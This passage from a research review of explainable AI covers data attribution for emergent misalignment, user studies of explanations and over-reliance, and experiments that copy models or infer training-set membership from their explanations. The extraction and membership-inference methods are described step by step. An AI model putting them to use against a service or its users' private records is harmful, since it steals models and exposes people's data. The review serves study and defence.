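where a(q) is the layer's internal values for the query. The only change from the ordinary formula is that the gradient of v·a(q) takes the place of the gradient of the query's loss. For the revenge question, the top themes were now oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This comparison of themes covers a single question, chosen as an illustration.

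Retraining provides stronger evidence. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it malicious in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Kowal and colleagues built four datasets in which half the examples were bad, ranked the examples, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on different portions. Removing the top-ranked examples made the model less malicious, and the concept method worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make the model more malicious than training on the full dataset.

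The advantage disappeared on real data. OpenAssistant is a collection of volunteer-written conversations, 2 or 3 percent of them toxic. Fine-tuning on all of it raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The best result came from a simpler filter, which scores each example by how far its internal values point along v and uses no gradients or Hessian. Training on the 5 percent of examples it rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. The filter was also about 20 times as fast.

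The filter measures what an example resembles rather than how training on it affects the model. It failed entirely in some tests where the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics, which don't look malicious. Both the filter and the concept method also require someone to name the trait in advance, so neither would help much in finding a problem nobody had thought of.

Simple baselines also do well in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own scored attempts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during this kind of training, then tried to find the steps that had taught it. Ranking the steps by gradient size, without reference to the behaviour, found the right ones 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance. In two of three training runs, this matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour, which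 would have seemed to work well without the comparison.

Such comparisons matter more when someone has a stake in the result. Schoenegger and Roth warn that a person acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report only the one that supports the claim they want to make about which data influenced a model.

### From inputs to internal units

Feature attribution can also score parts of the network itself, using the same formulas but with the values of neurons in one layer in place of pixels or words.

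The capped risk score from earlier, min(x₁ + x₂, 1), needs only one internal unit, h = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), with output f = 1 − h. For an applicant with both problems, h is 0, and for the baseline applicant it is 1. One way to measure the unit's effect is activation patching: run the model on the baseline applicant, replace h with its value from the other applicant, and see how the output changes. Here it rises from 0 to 1. Patching every unit in a large network would take far too many runs, so attribution patching estimates the change from the gradient:

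(new value − old value) × ∂f/∂h = (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1

The estimate is exact because the output depends linearly on h. The input gradients for the applicant with both problems were 0, and attributing the output to h instead of the inputs avoids this flat region. However, this doesn't show which of the two problems set h to 0, and the estimate can again be wrong when there are more layers between the unit and the output.

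Single neurons in language models often seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers frequently study learned features instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's values as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Circuit Tracing* shows how features in one layer contribute to features in later ones. It replaces some of the model's components with more interpretable ones trained to imitate them, then draws the contributions for a given prompt as an attribution graph. The graph describes this replacement model, so researchers still have to confirm that the original model takes the same steps.

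The first attribution graphs also left out the calculations that determine where attention moves information. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online research series, added them. The new graphs confirmed some hypotheses the researchers hadn't been able to validate before and revealed mechanisms they hadn't expected.

### SHAP on learned features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested how well attributions to learned features predict the effect of changing them. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the features in one layer of GPT-2. They computed SHAP values for the probe, then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed.

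A feature's SHAP importance correlated with the size of its measured effect at 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. For the direction of the effect, towards "wonderful" or "awful", the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The linear probe's plain weights correlated much better with direction, at 0.410.

The result for direction probably has more to do with averaging than with SHAP. In the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between two averages of the feature, one over 2,000 test sentences and one over 100 background sentences. Both groups are random samples of the same reviews, so the difference is mostly chance and can easily reverse the sign. SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this problem and predicted direction better than the averages did, though still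 weakly. In addition, SHAP explained the probe, while the experiment measured GPT-2, which may use the same feature differently.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input had similar trouble with direction. In the neural-network probe, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other (0.42 to 0.80) much more strongly than with the measured effects, so a researcher who took their agreement as evidence of accuracy would have been too confident.

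Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences to see whether SHAP could pick out the features that changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.792 when they added a positive or negative clause, but only 0.520 when they deleted a sentence's one emotional word. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single one stands out.

With only 116 features, a researcher can change each one and measure the result. Attribution would be more useful for choosing which of the autoencoder's 32,768 features to test, but correlations below 0.3 suggest that its rankings would often miss important features.

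## Experiments with people: do explanations help users judge a model?

Even an explanation that describes a model correctly is useful only if its reader draws the right conclusions from it. Suppose a doctor examines a chest X-ray with the help of a model that suggests a diagnosis and displays a heatmap. Researchers can measure three outcomes:

- Trust: how much the doctor believes the model, usually by the doctor's own rating.
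- Joint accuracy: how often the doctor's final diagnosis is correct.
- Error detection: how often the doctor rejects the model's suggestion when it is wrong. Researchers call the opposite, following a wrong suggestion, over-reliance.

Trust, joint accuracy and error detection can move in different directions. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and the heatmap leads the doctor to accept every prediction, trust rises and joint accuracy may rise too, but the doctor no longer catches any errors.

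### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They judged two cases without the help of a model and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model, for example to predict pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that influenced the predictions.

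Without a model, the clinicians were 73.0 percent accurate. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the standard model helped it. With the biased model, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The experiment gives no good evidence that heatmaps protect clinicians from a biased model, though it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit.

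Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These features were a clue, but to use it, a clinician had to realise that the model was picking up signs of age and treating age as evidence of pneumonia.

Other medical experiments have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of clinicians' performance with explanations. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were 82.5 percent accurate alone, 87.7 percent with a model's predictions and 88.5 percent with SmoothGrad maps as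 well, but the gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports a benefit from explanations.

### Heatmaps and similar images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared heatmaps with training images on the same task. They showed 320 lay users a photograph, an image classifier's label for it and the classifier's confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some users also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that give the label the highest score. Others saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label. Another group saw a heatmap from a separate network that finds the main object in a photograph and does not use the classifier.

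The table gives the users' average accuracy on everyday images and on dog breeds.

| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Main-object heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of the labels were wrong, partly because the researchers had altered some photographs to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 percent, better than any group did on dogs.

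Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often easy and hard cases occur. On everyday images, users' accuracy was 84.8 percent with confidence alone and up to 88.8 percent with a heatmap. But one of the heatmaps that helped did not depend on the classifier, so the benefit need not come from learning anything about the classifier.

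The similar images probably helped by showing users what the label means. If the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, users saw three lorikeets with blue and orange markings that the bird in the photograph lacked. But two dog breeds can look almost the same to a layperson, and on the altered dog photographs, both heatmaps and similar images tended to make users accept wrong labels.

A similar training example isn't necessarily an influential one. The researchers chose the images by their distance from the photograph in the classifier's last convolutional layer, and didn't estimate the effect of training without them. Removing the closest image may change nothing if it is one of many near-duplicates, and a mislabelled photograph that looks quite different may have a large effect. The search also covered only images with the predicted label, so it left out the bee-eaters that might have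 pushed the classifier towards the right answer. The experiment supports showing people similar cases to help them check a label, but it doesn't test influence functions.

Adebayo and colleagues tested influential training images in a user study that accompanied their X-ray experiments. They asked 200 participants to rate their willingness to recommend a model, with higher ratings meaning greater willingness. Participants who saw influential training images gave a median rating of 3 to both the sound model and the one that relied on a planted signal, whether or not they knew about the signal. Among participants who didn't know about it and saw no explanation, the median was 4 for both models. The training images seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart, although smaller differences may not show up in medians. The only group to reject the defective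 model knew about the signal and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user names.

Combining feature-based and example-based explanations may not help either. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared each kind, and the two combined, with AI advice given without an explanation, and found no evidence that any of them improved reliance.

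### Predicting the model's answers

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested this by collecting 2,166 responses from people who made predictions first without explanations and later with them. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave participants more help by letting them edit texts and see how the model's output and explanation changed. Participants still predicted the model's outputs for new texts only slightly better than chance, and explanations made no difference. This was true even for a linear model, whose word weights describe it completely.

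*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations that a language model writes about its own answers. Hong and Roth showed 28 people a yes-or-no question with the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Hong and Roth count this as an improvement, but a gain that small could come from looking at the question a second time.

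Some explanations misled people by being persuasive. In one explanation, GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that it would judge police officers to be in danger, although the comparison didn't show whether it would. Language models given the same test gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Their predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, so they are poor substitutes for human participants.

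### Sources beside a chatbot's answer

The most common aid for chatbot users is a list of sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of detail supporting the answer, three links, both or neither. The paragraph didn't necessarily reflect how a model had reached the answer.

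The first three columns of figures in the table come from the experiment. The last shows the calculated joint accuracy if 90 percent of the chatbot's answers were correct and people behaved the same way.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Joint accuracy | Joint accuracy with a 90% accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
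| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people accept more of the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong, while sources helped them tell the two apart. But with a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, an explanation alone would produce higher joint accuracy than sources alone, even though it leaves the most errors undetected. As chatbots become more accurate, experiments that measure only joint accuracy will increasingly favour whatever makes people agree with the chatbot.

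Explanations did help when they contained a visible mistake. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the figures in its explanation were 213 million people out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, and 83.3 percent when the explanation was consistent.

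In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. Accuracy was 60.1 percent when people clicked and 49.2 percent when they didn't, though this may be because careful people click more often. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions and rate their trust in the answers. Citations raised trust even when they were random links taken from other people's questions, although relevant links raised it more. Participants checked the citations for only about 10 percent of the answers that had them, and hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check.

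The effect on trust also depends on the type of question. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that sources increased trust in answers to factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored them for subjective ones.

Lower trust doesn't always make people more careful. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that matches the claims in a language model's answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 participants' trust in the model was a little under half a standard deviation lower with this display than with an ordinary one, but they relied on the model about as much. A study this small could miss a modest change in behaviour, and some participants had little time to edit the answers.

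In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who got supporting information from a language model judged answers fastest, but they also relied on and trusted the AI more than other participants did.

These displays show material that supports an answer, but that material may not have caused the model to give it, so the results may not carry over to displays of influential training texts.

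### How a correct explanation can mislead

People can misread attributions even when every score is accurate. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), people saw words' attribution scores displayed visually and rated how important the words were. Their ratings depended on the scores, but also on word length, sentence length, and how many explanations they had already seen. In a bank's letter, "delinquency" might seem more important than "debt" even if the two had the same score.

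*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found similar biases with SHAP values and with random scores. Random scores contain no real pattern for readers to notice, so the bias must come from how people read the display. The 2022 paper also showed that adjusting the display can compensate for word length.

Users may also mistake a heatmap, which shows which part of a photograph affected the label, for evidence that the label is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen observed that heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. If the network used the bird's body to call a bee-eater a lorikeet, a faithful heatmap highlights the bird, which can seem to confirm the wrong label. They also found that the correlation between users' accuracy and standard scores for how well a heatmap covers the labelled object was never above 0.22. A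 method can therefore do well on such benchmarks without helping users.

### Developers as readers

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong people. A developer knows what an attribution method calculates and can test a suspicion by editing inputs or retraining the model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, partly from whether a priest had visited. The association was real, but the predictions could go wrong if priests' visiting habits changed. A developer who notices this can remove the variable, but a doctor using the model can do little except distrust the prediction.

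Interviews support this division. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who worked with machine learning in fields such as health and recruitment. Only a few used explanations, and they used them to develop models, for example to debug single predictions. People who only used a finished system generally lacked the interest or time to examine its training data.

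There is less evidence that developers actually perform better. The small study of practitioners described in the first section and case studies such as the horse classifier offer some support, but the case studies don't show how often specialists miss a flaw. When Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen repeated their test on everyday images with 11 machine-learning researchers, the five who used Grad-CAM were 68.0 percent accurate, no better than lay users. The six who saw similar images were 76.7 percent accurate. These groups are very small, and the researchers were judging whether labels were right rather than debugging a model.

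Knowledge of the subject also helps people resist wrong suggestions, but many experts still follow them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

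Developers also want something different from training-data attribution than what researchers usually calculate. None of the ten people whom Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues interviewed had heard of it. The researchers then asked 31 model developers to set up a mock debugging tool for a bird classifier and a credit-scoring model. The developers could rank training examples by the effect of removing them, changing their labels or giving them more weight, and could measure that effect by the loss or by the model's probabilities. They had no clear preference among these options, and their choice of action depended on what they thought had caused the error. They clearly preferred seeing ten examples, the most the tool allowed, to seeing one. The effect of leaving out a single example is therefore a poor match for how these developers think about errors, though the researchers did not measure whether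 seeing groups of examples helped them find a bug.

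## Attack experiments: copying a model from its explanations

If a bank explains its decisions to applicants, a competitor can get explanations by submitting made-up applications. With enough answers, the competitor may be able to build a working copy of the bank's model, which is the aim of model extraction. The bank may object because the model is valuable, because applicants could use a copy to practise gaming the original, or because a copy makes it easier to attack the privacy of past borrowers. Researchers judge a copy by its accuracy (how often it is right) or its fidelity (how often it agrees with the original).

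An attacker can also train a copy on predictions alone, so an experiment has to show what the explanations add.

### One query for a linear model

The gradient of the small credit model, f = −4 + 3u + 1.2d, consists of its two weights, 3 and 1.2. Subtracting 3u + 1.2d from the score gives the intercept, −4, so one explained query reveals the whole model. Without the explanation, the attacker has to get three scores and solve three equations.

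Explanations reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model, and the reduction grows with the number of features. According to *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), copying a one-layer classifier of 784-pixel handwritten digits takes one query if the model returns an explanation, compared with 784 if it returns only predictions.

Returning a probability instead of the log odds doesn't help the bank. For the refused applicant with p = 0.23, the gradient of the probability is about (0.53, 0.21). Dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.177 gives 3 and 1.2 again.

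Other attributions are nearly as informative for a linear model. The exact SHAP value of credit use is 3 times the difference between the applicant's credit use and the average. If the attacker submits two applications with credit use of 0.5 and 0.3, the SHAP values differ by 0.6, and dividing that by the 0.2 difference in credit use gives the weight, 3. Two explained queries that differ in every feature are enough to recover all the weights, even if the attacker doesn't know the averages.

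### A jump in the gradient for each hidden unit

Milli and colleagues extended this idea to networks with one layer of hidden ReLU units. Each unit is either on or off, and the gradient is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on. The gradient stays constant within a region of inputs where no unit switches. At a boundary where one unit switches, the gradient jumps by that unit's contribution.

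The capped risk score, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), has a single hidden unit. Its gradient is (1, 1) at (0, 0) and (0, 0) at (3, 0), so the unit must switch off somewhere between them. The attacker queries the midpoint, (1.5, 0), and finds a gradient of (0, 0), so the unit switches off before x₁ = 1.5. Ten halvings narrow the location to an interval of 0.003 around x₁ = 1. The difference between the two gradients, (1, 1), gives the unit's weights, and the location gives its threshold.

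For a network with h hidden units, f(x) = Σ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0), the method has four steps:

1. Choose a random line through the space of inputs.
2. Halve a stretch of the line repeatedly until two very close points have different gradients. Their difference is wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ for one unit i.
3. Continue along the line until all h units have turned up.
4. Compare the network's outputs at 2h further points, and solve a set of linear equations to find the correct signs.

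Milli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, this method recovers the exact function using on the order of h log h queries. The logarithm comes from the halving, which needs finer resolution when more units share the line.

The number of parameters explains why the attacker can't do much better, and why an attack using only predictions needs more queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. Each prediction gives the attacker one number, so the attack needs on the order of 78,500 queries. A prediction with its gradient gives 785 numbers, so 100 queries could in principle be enough.

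The proof requires exact gradients at any input the attacker chooses. It covers only networks with one hidden layer and no constant terms. The hidden units' weight vectors must also be linearly independent, which is impossible if there are more hidden units than inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a credit model with 20 features and 100 hidden units, but an attacker might still be able to copy it.

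### Gradient attacks on image classifiers

For larger networks, Milli and colleagues used a simpler method, training a copy to match both the original's predictions and its gradients on a set of images. In 2018, their copy of a small convolutional digit classifier reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 queries without them. For a network of the same design trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the figures were 100 and 10,000 queries.

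Ten responses with gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, and 1,000 predictions with a score for each of ten digits contain 10,000. Gradients therefore let the attacker collect a similar amount of data with fewer queries, which helps if the service charges for each query or watches for heavy users.

The attack also worked with random noise instead of real images of digits. Using 10 gradient queries produced a copy with 84 percent accuracy, while using 10,000 predictions produced one with 71 percent.

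The advantage of using gradients shrank as the networks grew. Gradients reduced the number of queries about a thousandfold for the one-layer classifier, a hundredfold for the small convolutional networks and only tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger image networks. Gradients helped very little when the researchers tried to train a ResNet-18 to copy VGG11.

Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, considered an attacker who has no suitable images. The attacker trains a generator network to produce images on which the copy and the original disagree, then trains the copy on the original's outputs for those images. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the original's output changes with each pixel. Earlier attacks estimated this by altering the image slightly in a random direction and querying the original again, while MEGEX gets this information from the gradient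 explanation.

This removes only one query in seven from each round of training, compared with the earlier attack that used the fewest queries, but the exact gradients improve the generator much faster. With 20 million queries, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 92.3 percent accuracy with explanations and 80.6 percent without. In their September 2026 review of 25 attack studies, Oksuz and colleagues use figures from a later version of the work. In that version, the attack needed 2.5 million queries with explanations to match the accuracy it reached with 20 million queries without them.

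It is uncertain how much explanations help the attacker. The developers of the attack without explanations had reported 88.1 percent at 20 million queries. With that figure, the gap would shrink from nearly 12 points to about 4. On photographs of house numbers, explanations made no difference in the 2021 experiments, and both attacks reached about 92 percent within half a million queries. Even 2.5 million queries would be expensive and conspicuous on many services.

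Smoothing the gradients is not a reliable defence. Milli and colleagues found practically no difference between plain gradients and SmoothGrad, even though they chose the SmoothGrad settings that produced the best-looking saliency maps. Oksuz and colleagues report that in the later MEGEX experiments, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped the attacker on simpler images but were less effective on CIFAR-10. This may be because MEGEX needs the exact slope at each generated image, while a copy can still be trained to match gradients that are somewhat blurred.

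### Attacks guided by LIME and SHAP

Gradient attacks use the explanation as direct information about the function. *AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2024) instead uses LIME and SHAP explanations to choose its next queries. The attack starts with a few records, changes the features that the explanation ranks highest, submits the new records, and repeats. It then trains a copy on all the model's outputs. On a breast-cancer dataset, 100 queries were enough to closely copy a logistic regression model.

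Reviewers reproduced the team's results, but these didn't show how much of the attack's success came from the explanations. To find out, Magara, Zhang and colleagues separated the attack into its components in *CUTPURSE* (November 2026). They tested it on 30 combinations of six tabular datasets and five types of model.

The first experiment replaced the top-ranked features with random ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged. On average, SHAP rankings changed the copy's fidelity by −0.2 percentage points compared with random choice (95 percent interval −1.8 to 1.4), and LIME rankings changed it by −0.6 (−2.5 to 1.2). Rankings raised fidelity for some models and lowered it for others, in no predictable pattern.

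Unlike SHAP, LIME also gives ranges of feature values. Its usual software for tabular data divides each continuous feature into four bins with equal numbers of records, and the explanation gives the edges of the applicant's bin, such as credit use between 30 and 55 percent. AUTOLYCUS uses these edges to choose new values to test. Using them raised fidelity by 6.7 points on average and by up to 41 points, but the comparison was with moving one unit up or down from the current value, which hardly changes a feature that ranges over hundreds.

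The bin edges are quartiles of the data the service gave LIME and don't depend on the model, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without the service. The table shows the fidelity of copies made by different methods, including CUTPURSE, a new attack by Magara and colleagues that uses no explanations. The crop data have 17 classes and seven continuous features.

| Attack | Logistic regression, crop data | Decision tree, crop data | Average of all 30 |
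|---|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | 38.9% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| Service's ranking, no bin edges | 39.5% | 39.7% | 69.6% |
| Service's ranking and bin edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 80.4% | 77.6% | 76.3% |
| Random features, attacker's own bin edges | 82.3% | 77.9% | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | 91.6% | 89.9% | 80.1% |

CUTPURSE combines the attacker's own bin edges with more varied records. It also takes pairs of records with different predictions and halves the distance between them eight times to get close to the point where the prediction changes. It beat AUTOLYCUS by about 7 points on datasets with continuous features but did 2.5 points worse on the two datasets with only categorical features.

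The attacker needs little data to calculate useful edges. On the crop data, one record per class was enough to match the service's edges for both models in the table. The service's edges were clearly better, by 5.4 points on average, only when the attacker had no data for most of the classes.

A bank that withholds bin edges would therefore stop AUTOLYCUS in its original form but not a slightly better attack. This conclusion assumes that the attacker receives probabilities, has some realistic records and knows what type of model to train. SHAP values are still a risk, because their sizes are enough to recover the weights of a linear model. The attack ignores those sizes and uses the values only to rank features.

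This kind of guidance hardly works with images. AUTOLYCUS failed with pixel-level LIME and SHAP because, according to Oksuz and colleagues, the explanations were not informative enough. Heatmaps can still help as additional training targets. In a study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, Yan and colleagues trained copies to reproduce the original's explanations as well as its predictions. This raised accuracy by up to 1.25 points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10, compared with training on predictions alone.

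### Measuring what the explanation adds

Oksuz and colleagues define marginal leakage as the difference an explanation makes to an otherwise identical attack:

Δ = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is a measure of success, such as fidelity, and A is the attack. The attacker receives the prediction o in both cases but the explanation e only in the first. K is what the attacker already knows, and Q is the number of queries. Many studies change several of these things at once, for example by giving the attack with explanations a better way to choose queries, so their results don't isolate the effect of the explanations.

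The measured risk also depends on the choice of attack. For the logistic regression model in the table, the service's ranking and bin edges raise the basic attack's fidelity by 41.5 points, from 38.9 to 80.4 percent. But an attacker can get 82.3 percent with home-made bin edges, and 91.6 percent with CUTPURSE. The bank should be concerned with the difference between the best attack with explanations and the best attack without them. That difference can't be negative, because an attacker can always ignore the explanation. Showing that the LIME explanations increase the risk for this model would require an attack that uses them and achieves a fidelity above 91.6 percent.

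Query counts can also be misleading, because one request for a LIME or SHAP explanation may make the service run its model thousands of times, while a gradient takes one backward pass. Oksuz and colleagues recommend reporting the number of requests and, where meaningful, the number of model runs they required. They also recommend plotting fidelity against queries, since final accuracy alone may not show whether explanations saved ten queries or millions.

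### Five ways to obtain an explanation

The formula treats the explanation as something the service returns. Oksuz and colleagues found five routes by which attackers obtain one:

- Release by the service: the attacker submits a record and receives its explanation, as in the attacks by Milli and colleagues.
- Derivation by the attacker: the service returns only predictions, and the attacker calculates an explanation from them or from a copy of the model.
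- Secondary disclosure: the attacker gets an explanation meant for someone else, such as a refusal letter that the applicant posted online or a thief took from the bank's files.
- Privileged access: the attacker can use information from training or debugging, such as influence scores.
- A released global explanation: the bank publishes a simple model that approximates its real one, and anyone can study it without sending queries.

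Turning off the explanation service blocks only the first route. Milli and colleagues also give a version of their attack that needs no explanations. It raises each of the d inputs slightly, one at a time, and estimates the gradient from the changes in the output. This takes about d times as many queries but still recovers the network. For such networks, explanations save the attacker time and money but don't reveal anything the attacker couldn't learn from predictions. Rounding the predictions would make the estimates less accurate, because the changes in the output are so small.

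Estimating a gradient pixel by pixel takes too many queries for large images, and defences can easily detect the altered pictures. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (Zhao, 2024) reduces the number of queries by altering whole patches of similar pixels, much as LIME does, and then filtering out extreme values. Oksuz and colleagues also describe an attack on image classifiers in which explanations derived by the attacker gave part of the advantage of those returned by the service.

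The routes also differ in what they expose. Release and derivation matter most for extraction, because someone copying a model can usually choose the queries. A single stolen letter may reveal a lot about the applicant but little about the bank's whole model.

### Large language models

Nobody appears to have shown that feature attributions make it easier to copy a current large language model. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 13 extraction studies, which used images, tables and graphs, and they call the evidence on text and language-model interfaces sparse. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) describes attackers who train a copy on a model's answers, recover some of its parameters or steal its prompts, but it has no separate category for attacks that use explanations.

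The effect is likely to be smaller than in the digit experiments. The benefit of gradients had already fallen to tenfold for image networks that are tiny by current standards. Attribution methods for text also usually return one score per token, so an explanation of a 1,000-token prompt contains 1,000 numbers, while the full gradient with respect to the embeddings would contain millions. A service that returned full gradients would give an attacker more information, but no experiment has measured how much that would help.

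If explanations did reduce the number of queries, they could also make attacks harder to notice. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that attacks on language models use many queries that each look ordinary, so the suspicious pattern may emerge only over a long series of them. An attacker who needed a tenth as many queries would leave a much shorter series to examine.

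## Attack experiments: recovering personal data from explanations, and the defences

Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, a successful attack reveals that the person was a patient there. If the model covers only people with diabetes, the attack also reveals the diagnosis. Reconstruction attacks go further and recover what a record contains. Explanations can help with both kinds of attack, and they can expose the person whose case they explain as well as the people in the training data.

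### Why a small gradient suggests a training record

In the basic attack by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker submits a person's record and calculates how much the scores in the returned feature attribution v vary:

Var(v) = Σ (vᵢ − average of v)²

If the result is below a threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data.

The attack works because a model's gradients are small where it is confident. In the small credit model, the gradient of the refused applicant's default probability was (0.53, 0.21), with a variance of about 0.05. For someone with a default probability of 99 percent, the gradient is (0.030, 0.012), with a variance of about 0.00016. Training pushes a model towards confident answers on its training examples, and a network that has nearly memorised them is often much less confident about new records. Low variance therefore suggests that a record was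 in the training set, but does not prove it, because the model is also confident about some new records.

To choose the threshold, the attacker trains stand-in models, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, so they can see which threshold works best. A threshold chosen with three shadow models worked nearly as well as the best possible one.

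### Where the attack worked

Shokri and colleagues ran 100 attacks on each of six datasets. Half the candidate records were members, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Data | Features | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | worked |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | worked |
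| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | failed |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | failed |
| Hospital (diabetes patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | failed |
| Adult (census records) | 104 | 85% | 85% | failed |

The Hospital and Adult models did about as well on new records as on their training records, so an attacker had little difference to find. Even attacks that used the loss failed on them. The image networks had overfitted badly, but the variance of the gradient fluctuated so much between photographs that a single threshold was useless.

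Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation leaked about as much as the plain gradient or somewhat less. Attacks on SmoothGrad and LIME did no better than guessing. The LIME test was small because each explanation took seconds to compute. Its models were trained on only 1,000 records, and with so few records even the gradient attack failed on the Purchase dataset.

The explanations added little or nothing for an attacker who knew the loss. Anyone who has a borrower's record, knows whether the borrower defaulted and receives the model's probability can calculate the loss. When Shokri and colleagues combined the loss, the prediction and the explanation, the attack did no better than with the best of the three alone. Explanations can add more when a service hides its probabilities and returns only a decision and an explanation.

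### Why average accuracy hides the risk

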